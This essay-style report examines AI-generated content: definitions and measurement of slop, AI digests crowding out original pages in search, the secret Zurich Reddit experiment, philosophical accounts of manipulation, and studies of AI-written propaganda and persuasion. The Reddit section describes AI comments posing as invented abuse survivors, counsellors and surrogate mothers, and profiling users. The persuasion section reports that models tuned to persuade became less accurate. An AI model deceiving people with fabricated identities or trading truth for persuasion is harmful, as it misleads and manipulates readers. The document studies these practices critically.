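That seems the right result. If the company replaced its padded pages with pages based on repair records, its motive would be the same, but it would no longer be wronging searchers. The company might still suffer for its old pages. *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery* (Southern, 2026) reports that, according to John Mueller of Google, the company's systems may go on judging a site by the low-value pages it used to have.

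### Slop

The same useful pages might still be slop, Simon Willison's word for AI content that is unrequested and unreviewed. His May 2024 post *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* gives the example of a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights. Readers of a travel guide have asked for recommendations, so by "unrequested" Willison presumably meant that they hadn't asked for unchecked ones.

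His test concerns how someone made and shared the text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to measure slop from the words alone. They asked 19 experts in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and grouped the answers into seven kinds of fault: irrelevance, low information density, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, judged whether each text was slop overall, and highlighted its faults.

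The editors often highlighted the same passages, but they agreed on whether a text was slop about as often as chance would produce. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs of editors scored between −0.12 and 0.11. This measure can understate agreement when one answer is much less common than the other, but an alternative that allows for this reached only 0.21. The more faults the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop, and irrelevance was the strongest predictor. GPT-5, a 2025 model given the same guide, identified only 12% of the texts the editors had called slop.

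Shaib and colleagues also point out that human writing can read as slop, and their measure can count it as such. Willison uses the term only for AI-generated content.

The pages based on repair records are relevant, dense and accurate, so this measure would probably miss them. They also wouldn't fit the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of slop, "content on the internet that is of very low quality", quoted in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026). Li and Banks studied 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop, mostly about images and video, and found that users most often pointed to visible defects that better models remove, such as distorted faces and misspelled signs.

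The pages still meet Willison's definition if the company published thousands of them unread. Each page might be correct, but nobody at the company would know. Having a person check the pages would take them outside the definition even if the text stayed the same, but improving the writing would not.

### The case for letting the category lapse

There is a good case for no longer calling mass-produced pages spam if they are accurate and useful. Kommers, Duede and colleagues argue in *Why Slop Matters* (2026) that people want more content than humans can supply, because many subjects have too small an audience to justify the cost of writing about them. The owners of an obscure dishwasher, for example, are a small audience, and they gain nothing if Google hides the only page that explains their error code because the same site has 5,000 other pages.

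Google's rankings may already work roughly like this. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, studied AI text in search results, and Law (2026) summarized the findings in the title *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*. Search Engine Journal reports that in June 2026 the average AI-text score was 27.1% for pages in first place and 30.9% for those in tenth. The difference is small, but the comparison covers only pages that reached the top ten, so it excludes any that Google had already filtered out. Ahrefs also found that pages with mostly AI text were less likely to be in Google's index.

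### Crowding out

The argument for dropping the spam category is based only on how one page affects one reader. Google tells its raters that spam may also affect other people's pages, discouraging good work by "crowding out pages created with effort, originality, talent, or skill".

This can happen even if the pages that crowd out others are good. Suppose a mechanic takes dishwashers apart and publishes what she finds. Twenty sites then use a model to combine her page with a few others into a clear, accurate digest. Readers get their answer, but the first page of results has only about ten places, so the digests can push her page off it and she may lose the visits that paid for her work. If she stops publishing, the digests have nothing new to draw on.

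In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated the addition of AI-written articles to search results. For each of 1,000 queries, they collected ten pages through Google and had a small language model write 20 articles by combining some of them. The articles were correct 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the original pages. The researchers added the articles one at a time and ranked the results in two ways, by matching keywords and with a language model. The small model that wrote the articles then answered each query from the top results.

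| AI articles added to ten originals | AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten (keywords / language model) | Correct answers (keywords / language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% / 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% / 45% | 69% / 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% / 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% / 80% | 68% / 70% |

By the end, the originals held only about two of the top ten places, but the answers were about as accurate as before, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Much of the shift would have happened in a random draw, where 20 articles out of 30 would fill about two-thirds of the places, and the ranking methods caused the rest.

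In a second simulation, the researchers added deliberately misleading articles. The language model kept almost all of them out of the top ten, which protected readers. Filtering for quality did not protect the original authors, however, because the model had let accurate digests take 80% of the places.

The simulation leaves out much of what a real search engine can use, such as a site's reputation and the links pointing to it. The model that wrote the articles was also told to include keywords that would help them rank. The experiment had no real authors, so it can't show whether any would give up.

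Whether search systems favour machine-written text can depend on how they are trained. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared search models before and after training on a widely used collection of search queries. The models had mixed preferences before this training and consistently leaned towards AI text afterwards. One model, Contriever, switched from preferring human writing to preferring AI versions of the same passages. Different training might therefore reduce the bias, although it would not limit how many pages spammers can produce.

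Evidence from the live web is more reassuring about Google's results. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites a survey by the company Graphite in which people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search and AI 14%. Such figures depend on telling human and AI writing apart, which is difficult when so many people write with AI's help. AI search tools may be more exposed to AI-generated pages. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, cites a study in which about one in six of these tools' sources was an AI-generated website.

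The supply of these pages is also growing fast. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly requests for adverts on AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Such pages could plausibly crowd out others, but these figures measure advertising activity rather than search ranking, so they don't show that this has already happened in Google's main results.

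Google's wording deals with some of the danger. Its public policy refers to value to users, which a good digest has. The *General Guidelines* ask raters to consider value "compared to other similar pages on the web", and an accurate digest can fail that test because it contains nothing new. But Google also accepts that a paraphrase can be valuable, for example when an expert explains a government policy in plain language. The first clear digest of the mechanic's findings might be valuable in the same way. The twentieth might be just as well written but add nothing to the other nineteen. A rater who looked only at the twentieth could not tell that it was redundant, and improving it would not restore the mechanic's place in the search results.

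The same objection applies to Google's own AI Overviews, which also summarize other people's pages and appear above them. Google's spam policies forbid site owners from manipulating these answers, but they don't address the visits that sources may lose to an accurate answer.

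## The Reddit experiment and what makes influence manipulative

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum with nearly four million members. Many of the comments made good points, and many also contained a life story that the AI had invented. Who the writer is matters more on a discussion forum than in an explanation of a dishwasher's error code, because forum members often support their arguments with their own experiences.

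Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and ask other people to argue against it. If a reply persuades them to reconsider, they award it a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The researchers admitted breaking this rule and apologised in a note to the moderators, who published it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the note. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

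### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft that they never published. They assigned new posts at random to three groups. In the generic group, language models were given only the post they were replying to. In the personalized group, another model estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the writing models used these estimates. In the "community aligned" group, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

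For each post, the system wrote 16 replies. A language model judged them in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it went up to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* includes some of the comments that passed this check. One account claimed to be a man who was sexually abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes an account that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while opposing a ban on paid surrogacy, and others that posed as doctors,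 lawyers and veterans.

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that 42.9% contained a first-person claim to some identity or experience. A language model labelled the comments, so the figure is approximate. The comments also contained a good deal of ordinary argument. About three-quarters referred to an outside source, such as a law or a research report, and a similar share agreed with or conceded something to the other person. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) reports that its writer read dozens of the comments, thought most of them seemed reasonable and genuine, and nodded along more than once.

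The researchers reported that no member of the forum suggested that an AI might have written the comments. Reddit did not know about the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### How much the comments persuaded

The draft gives the share of each group's comments that earned a delta, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in a sample of this size).

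| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Written by people | 3% | 2–3% |

The paper remained a draft, so no journal's reviewers checked these figures. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded every post that later disappeared from the forum, a step that needed checking because it left only 478. If the three groups were about the same size, their rates imply about 70 deltas on those 478 posts. If the excluded posts produced no deltas, the rate over all 1,061 is only 6.6%. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a similarly low rate of 7.7%.

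Both figures are still more than twice the human rate, but well below the "three to six times" the researchers reported. They did not say whether they had also excluded deleted posts from the human figure. The original comparison may be fair if they had, but otherwise it overstates the AI's advantage.

The released archive does not record which group a comment belonged to, so nobody can use it to recheck the finding that personalized and generic comments did almost equally well. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text, so their work doesn't show whether the invented life stories earned more deltas than plain argument. A delta shows only what someone was willing to concede in the thread, and the researchers described no attempt to find out whether people still held their new opinions a month later.

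### The reaction

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. The moderators had asked the university to block publication. In a reply quoted by Retraction Watch, the university called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. But its ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

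Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media. The university then said it would investigate and that the researchers had decided for themselves not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that the researchers apologised for the discomfort they had caused and permanently stopped using the data.

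The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers also told the model that profiled Reddit users not to worry about ethics or privacy because the users "have provided informed consent", although none of them had.

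The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. But most of the anger was about deception and the lack of consent, and would have remained even if every comment had been wise. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the researchers had been "actively manipulating members of the subreddit". A reader commenting below the article disagreed, arguing that a comment persuades through its words, no matter who or what wrote them.

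### What manipulation might be

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys the main proposals and the difficult cases for each.

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, but this leaves out most manipulation. Someone on the receiving end of a guilt trip, for example, may think hard before giving in. The proposal would best fit subliminal adverts if they worked the way people imagine, with a message that flashes past too quickly to notice and makes the viewer want a Coke. Broadening it to cover every non-rational influence would also condemn a lot of harmless behaviour, such as showing people a graphic warning about smoking or wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

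Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treated manipulation as leading people astray. He compared the manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs are ideally true, and people attend to what is relevant. Desires match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Philosophers call views of this kind trickery accounts.

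Manipulation covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is anxious about possible layoffs at work. Jack reminds her about her job so that she will be too worried to stand up to him. What he says is true but has nothing to do with the holidays. So an accurate message can be manipulative if the sender chose its facts to distract or unsettle the reader.

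Open pressure is harder for the trickery account to explain. A teenager who nags for a new phone isn't tricking the parent, who knows what is going on and may correctly judge that buying the phone is worth it to stop the nagging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replied in 2025 that people who yield to manipulative pressure make a different kind of mistake, by acting against their own better judgement. That may be true of many people who give in, but a parent who thinks buying the phone is worth it is following their own judgement.

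Other philosophers explain manipulation in terms of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King wrote in 1986 about a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. This isn't coercion, because the patient could still refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Plenty of manipulators apply no pressure, though. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys Othello with hints and a misplaced handkerchief. Most writers on pressure accept this and regard pressure as only one form of manipulation.

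Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In a passage quoted in Klenk (2021), *(Online) manipulation*, they explain that the target is not conscious of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This definition separates manipulation from arguments and threats, which normally happen in the open. Klenk objects that manipulation can happen in the open too. For example, the victim of a guilt trip often knows what the other person is doing and feels guilty anyway.

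Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reason for the target to think, feel or act that way. Moti Gorin similarly argues that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons", although the target may still reason well. A campaigner might test ten slogans and use whichever wins the most votes, without asking whether it is true. On Klenk's view this is manipulative even if the slogan is true, because the campaigner would have used it even if it were false.

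But the job applicant in the smart suit is much like the campaigner. He wears it because suits make a good impression, and never asks whether it gives the employer a reason to hire him. If that makes him a manipulator, nearly everyone is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further question about all accounts of this type, including Gorin's: which reasons must the influence track? For example, an argument that a policy will save a voter money tracks the voter's interests but may leave out every moral objection to the policy.

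Each account has trouble with some familiar example, so a few philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition. Joel Rudinow counted influence as manipulation if it either deceives a person or plays on a supposed weakness of theirs. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that any set of conditions will capture every case.

### Three versions of one comment

The accounts agree more about particular messages than about definitions. Suppose a member of r/changemyview argues for a ban on paid surrogacy, and a research team's AI replies that a ban would send couples to countries where surrogate mothers have less legal protection. Assume this is true and a good reason to hesitate. The team wants a delta, and it can present the argument in three ways.

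The false-story comment begins with a claim that the writer once carried a child for another couple and is glad she did. The bare comment contains only the argument and leaves readers to assume that a person wrote it. The labelled comment contains the same argument after an opening statement that an AI wrote it for researchers studying persuasion.

| Account: is the comment manipulative? | False-story comment | Bare comment | Labelled comment | The verdict depends mainly on |
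|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly read | No | No | No | Whether the reader can deliberate at all |
| Bypassing reason, loosely read | Yes, if sympathy does some of the persuading | No | No | The kind of appeal the comment makes |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes | Only if the missing facts about the author are relevant | No | The quality of what the reader is given to think with |
| Pressure | Only if the story makes it awkward to disagree | No | No | The sender's conduct |
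| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | Only if the hidden author or purpose helps to persuade | No | The sender's conduct |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk, Gorin) | Yes | Only if the team didn't care whether the argument was good | Only if the team didn't care whether the argument was good | The sender's conduct |

The good argument doesn't excuse the false story in the comment. If the argument would have changed the reader's mind by itself, the team didn't need the story. Otherwise, the story did the persuading, and the quality of the argument is irrelevant. The comment is not manipulative only under the strict version of the bypassing account, because a reader who weighs a stranger's testimony is still reasoning, though from false evidence. Under the pressure account, the comment is manipulative if the reader feels unable to contradict a woman about her own pregnancy.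 Many people would feel even less able to contradict a man who says he was abused as a boy.

The bare comment is harder to judge. Noggle counts the deliberate omission of a relevant fact as manipulation, such as a charity not mentioning how much of each donation goes on overheads. Whether AI authorship is relevant depends on what the reader is relying on. The point about foreign surrogates is equally good whoever makes it, and a reader can look up the law. But people don't look everything up, and they may be more trusting when someone seems to have taken the trouble to write to them. One commenter at Retraction Watch said that being open to persuasion online depended on a sense of talking to a real person.

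The hidden-influence account depends on the answer to nearly the same question. Everyone who posts on r/changemyview expects the replies to try to change their mind, and they can inspect the arguments. But the team hid who wrote the replies and why. Hiding this influenced readers if they would have been more suspicious of the same argument from a labelled AI, but not if they would have found it just as convincing.

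To apply Klenk's account, we have to know why the team chose the argument. In the real experiment, the researchers skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which would have prevented some factual errors. But their human check was for harm, and they described no check for truth. A reviewer who cared about truth could not have approved the story of the abused boy. By Klenk's standard, the researchers were careless even about the comments that happened to be sound, much as the campaigner was about a true slogan.

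Some philosophers doubt that a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone. That doubt matters little here, because people designed the system, read its comments and posted them.

The labelled comment isn't manipulative on any of these accounts as long as the team cares about giving good reasons. The accounts disagree if the comment uses a worse argument. If the AI admits what it is but cites a frightening statistic that is true and that the team knows to be irrelevant, the comment is manipulative on Noggle's, Klenk's and Gorin's accounts. On the hidden-influence account, it is manipulative only if the reader couldn't easily spot the diversion, and on the pressure account it isn't manipulative. A better argument can therefore answer the objection that the sender gives people bad reasons, but not an objection about concealment or pressure. It is also only weak evidence that the sender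 cared whether the reader had good reasons.

Tailoring can partly hide the influence of even a labelled comment. Suppose the system infers from a woman's old posts that she is a conservative in her forties, and it picks the argument about surrogates abroad because such readers tend to find it convincing. She knows that an AI wrote to her, but not that it profiled her or that someone with a different history would have received a different argument. For Noggle, the influence could still be innocent because the argument is true and relevant. For Klenk, it depends on whether the team used the profile to find the reasons that matter to her or merely ones that would persuade her.

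### Can good content excuse manipulation?

The researchers defended the experiment by pointing to its importance for society. That defence could work only if a good enough purpose can justify manipulation. A murder can't be justified, because "murder" means wrongful killing, so someone defending a killing has to argue that it was not murder. If "manipulation" likewise means wrongful influence, someone who defends a message by its accuracy or good effects has to show that it was not manipulation.

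Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as inherently wrong. Allen Wood argues that we should use the word for objective facts about a situation, such as deception, and then discuss whether those facts make the conduct wrong. To test whether manipulation is always wrong, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. An interrogator who manipulates her into revealing its location seems to do the right thing.

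There are two ways to explain why. Manipulation might be wrong pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator acts rightly on balance, but should have used an honest method if one would have worked. Or manipulation might be wrong only prima facie, meaning that we should presume it is wrong unless something about the situation removes that presumption. A footballer who tricks a goalkeeper into diving the wrong way then has nothing to regret. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all, and the rest is wrong but sometimes justified. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts as manipulation many of the small, tactful ways people put each other at ease.

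On any of these views, good content can only partly excuse manipulation. Suppose the false-story comment leads a reader to a true belief about surrogacy. She is no worse off, and may be better informed. Yet few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, and this reader reached the truth partly for a bad reason, since the woman whose experience impressed her doesn't exist. If manipulation is wrong pro tanto, the benefit may count in the team's favour, but the team still had a reason to leave the story out.

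The researchers' appeal to importance has the same problem, because they might have learned as much by less objectionable means. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. The researchers answered that only people who are unaware of the AI will react as they would to a real propagandist. That is a serious argument for hiding that an AI wrote the comments, but it doesn't justify inventing the abused boy or the surrogate mother. The researchers could have told the models never to invent a biography and still measured how well undisclosed arguments persuade. That study would still have been open to objection, but it would have been less objectionable than the one they ran.

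People who write rules against manipulation, including lawmakers and AI companies, have to decide whether calling something manipulation already means it is wrong or only raises the question. Anne Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right.

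Gibert's approach suits the bare comment, which most accounts hesitate to call manipulative. Posting it broke the forum's rule about who may take part in debates, and it made people the subjects of an experiment without asking them. Neither objection depends on how the comment affected anyone's reasoning. A forum that banned only manipulation might have to allow the comment, and its members would keep debating with an AI they had never agreed to admit.

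## Propaganda and political persuasion

The Zurich researchers had an AI pose as invented people for a study. Governments and political groups also use invented people to win support, and most of us would call the result propaganda. The word can refer to what a message contains, such as lies and appeals to fear, or to who sends it and why. Better writing can remove the lies and appeals to fear without changing the sender or the purpose.

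### What makes something propaganda

*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) traces the word "propaganda" to the 17th century, when it referred to spreading the Catholic faith. Following a 1939 account by Miller, the paper says people can recognise propaganda by its aim to persuade, its large audience, its service to one group's agenda, and its faulty reasoning or emotional appeals. It also quotes the US-based Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which in 1938 defined propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" towards ends chosen in advance.

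A calm, well-argued article can meet the 1938 definition of propaganda without fitting Miller's description. But nearly every advert and election leaflet can meet that definition too, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with propaganda.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul focused on the sender in his book *Propaganda* (1962). He defined propaganda as an organised group's use of psychological manipulation to draw a mass of people into its actions. He expected it to rely more and more on facts and statistics, and rejected the common belief that it consists of lies. He also thought that people who receive too many facts forget the details and keep only a general impression.

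In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley described a kind of propaganda that is presented as serving an ideal but tends to erode it. Such propaganda can be true and sincere. If a politician in the United States warns an audience that there are Muslims among them, the statement is true, but it can lead people to see their neighbours as a threat. Stanley did not think all propaganda was bad, because some of it uses emotion to bring people closer to an ideal.

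Ellul and Stanley would agree that an accurate, well-written article can be propaganda. Many of the programs researchers have built to detect propaganda do not look for this kind.

### Classifiers that look for techniques

SemEval is a series of competitions for software that analyses language. For the 2020 contest, Da San Martino and colleagues collected 536 news articles from 49 outlets, 13 of which a media-rating site had labelled as propaganda. Professional annotators marked 8,981 passages that used any of 14 techniques, including loaded language (words with strong emotional force), name-calling, slogans, flag-waving and appeals to fear. Competing teams wrote software to find such passages and identify the technique in each.

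The best program for finding propaganda passages was right about roughly 57% of the text it flagged, and it found about 47% of the text the annotators had marked. The best program for naming the technique used in a passage was correct 62% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both false alarms and misses, it scored 77 for loaded language and 74 for name-calling, but only 8 for a category that included "bandwagon" appeals, which urge people to do something because everyone else is doing it. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) reports that most of the newer language models it tested also did well on loaded language and name-calling but had trouble with clichés, bandwagon appeals and false choices between two options.

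The contest left out "card stacking", which means selecting facts that favour one side, because an annotator would have to compare several sources to notice it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example from a conservative German newspaper. The newspaper reported a poll in which only half the respondents thought that the public broadcaster ARD was politically balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left. It did not mention the 19% who thought ARD was conservative. The published figures are correct and the language is mild, so a program that looks for the 14 techniques would find little.

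Fact-checking would not help either, because nothing in the article is false. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) explains that detecting this kind of bias requires comparing the facts a writer chose with others that were available. To do that here, a program would need the full poll.

Whether the classifier has missed propaganda depends on how propaganda is defined. Under the 1938 definition, an article designed to turn readers against ARD is propaganda, and the classifier has missed it. If propaganda must contain emotional appeals or faulty reasoning, the article may not qualify, although it leaves readers with the same false impression. Miller's description can still cover it if choosing facts unfairly counts as faulty reasoning, but the classifier can't detect unfair selection from one article alone.

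In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), researchers told three language models to write propaganda. The models used more loaded language and exaggeration than human propagandists did, though two of them used less name-calling. However, the models were writing in their usual style, and a propagandist can ask for a calmer article.

### Rules about behaviour

Social media companies can also look at how an account behaves. In 2019, Camille François, who studied influence campaigns at the company Graphika, divided disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, and better writing changes only the content.

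Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bans "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which it defines as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts central to the operation. Meta says it acts on the behaviour regardless of what the accounts post or who runs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing "the true identity or intentions" of those responsible.

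The table applies these definitions and rules to a calm, accurate but selective article like the one about ARD.

| Test | A party publishes the article under its own name | A foreign government publishes it through a fake newspaper and fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's description | Propaganda only if unfair selection counts as faulty reasoning | The same |
| 1938 definition | Propaganda | Propaganda |
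| Ellul | Propaganda if it belongs to an organised campaign of psychological manipulation | The same |
| Stanley | Propaganda of the harmful kind only if it erodes an ideal it claims to serve | Probably propaganda of the harmful kind, because it poses as independent journalism |
| SemEval-2020 techniques | Nothing to flag | Nothing to flag |
| Meta's rule | Allowed | Forbidden |

Meta's rule forbids the secret campaign however good the article is, but it allows the party to mislead readers if it publishes openly. François's division helps explain why a company might accept that gap. To judge the article, Meta would have to decide which facts about ARD matter, but it can remove a fake account without taking a side.

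Rules about behaviour can still fail when violations go undetected. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message word for word. Repetition makes people more likely to believe a claim, but identical posts also make the network easier to detect. A language model can remove that clue by rewording the posts, as it does in spam, but the accounts are still fake and coordinated.

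### Propaganda written by AI

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could replace a human propagandist. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a sentence or two of the original article and three examples of propaganda on other subjects, and had it write three articles.

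In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the six topics and said how much they agreed with each topic's main claim. Their answers on the other four topics, which they had not read about, served as the comparison.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
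| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after researchers improved its instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic, with improved instructions | 52.7% |

The last row probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve. Goldstein and colleagues selected the articles that had most persuaded these same respondents, and some of those articles may have scored well by chance.

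The real propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of readers thought it was well written. GPT-3's articles did at least as well on questions about writing style, yet persuaded slightly fewer people. So the errors had not stopped the originals from persuading readers, and correcting the English was not enough to make the articles more persuasive. The experiment measured agreement just after reading, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted, and many of the claims may have been new to readers.

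In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and published under the names of invented journalists. Until September 2023, it copied most of its articles from other sites, mainly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

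The researchers could date the change because the published text sometimes included the model's instructions. One article contained a note that it had been written in a cynical tone about the US government and NATO, as requested. Such slips mark careless machine writing, and a more careful operator would remove them.

Wack and colleagues examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the period before the change. Articles also covered a wider mix of topics on average, rising from 0.29 to 0.45 on a measure of variety within each article, but this is only indirect evidence about the range of the whole site. The researchers could not rule out other changes at the site, and the Hamas attack of 7 October affected the news in the same months.

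To test persuasion, researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that DC Weekly published before the change and ten it published after. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

Most of DC Weekly's articles probably served as background for a few planted stories. Accurate articles about crime or police pay, like the good posts of Alexander's propagandabots, would have made the planted stories easier to believe. The site helped spread more than a dozen fabricated stories, one of which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media.

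### How far the campaigns reach

AI companies can see some of these campaigns being prepared because the operators use the companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concluded that a campaign's engagement seemed to depend more on the popularity of the accounts that posted the AI-generated content than on the content itself. In a dating scam in the same report, targeted adverts seem to have brought in much of the audience.

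Propaganda operators still need accounts, websites and followers, which a language model can't create just by writing text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators usually combine AI with these older tools, and that one Chinese operator used models from several companies.

Propagandists can use AI to run fake accounts as well as to write text. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported that the company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. The Russian accounts that OpenAI banned in August were promoting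 the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and so has more use for sober articles than for slogans.

These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught, and campaigns that drew attention were presumably easier to catch. The reports support the view that good text alone does not attract an audience, but they can't show how well undiscovered campaigns have done.

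### Facts as a means of persuasion

An article has to persuade every reader with the same words, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. The work later appeared in the journal *Science*. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers count 76,977 participants across three experiments. (The Oxford researcher Felix Simon puts the number at more than 42,000, perhaps because some people took part more than once.)

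Conversations with a model lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by about nine points on average, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions. For some models, a second program, called a "reward model", predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply.

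| Change | Effect on opinion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the first stage of training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when all had the same further training |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024, with different further training | +3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open-source models | +2.3 | Fell by 2.2 percentage points |
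| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions |

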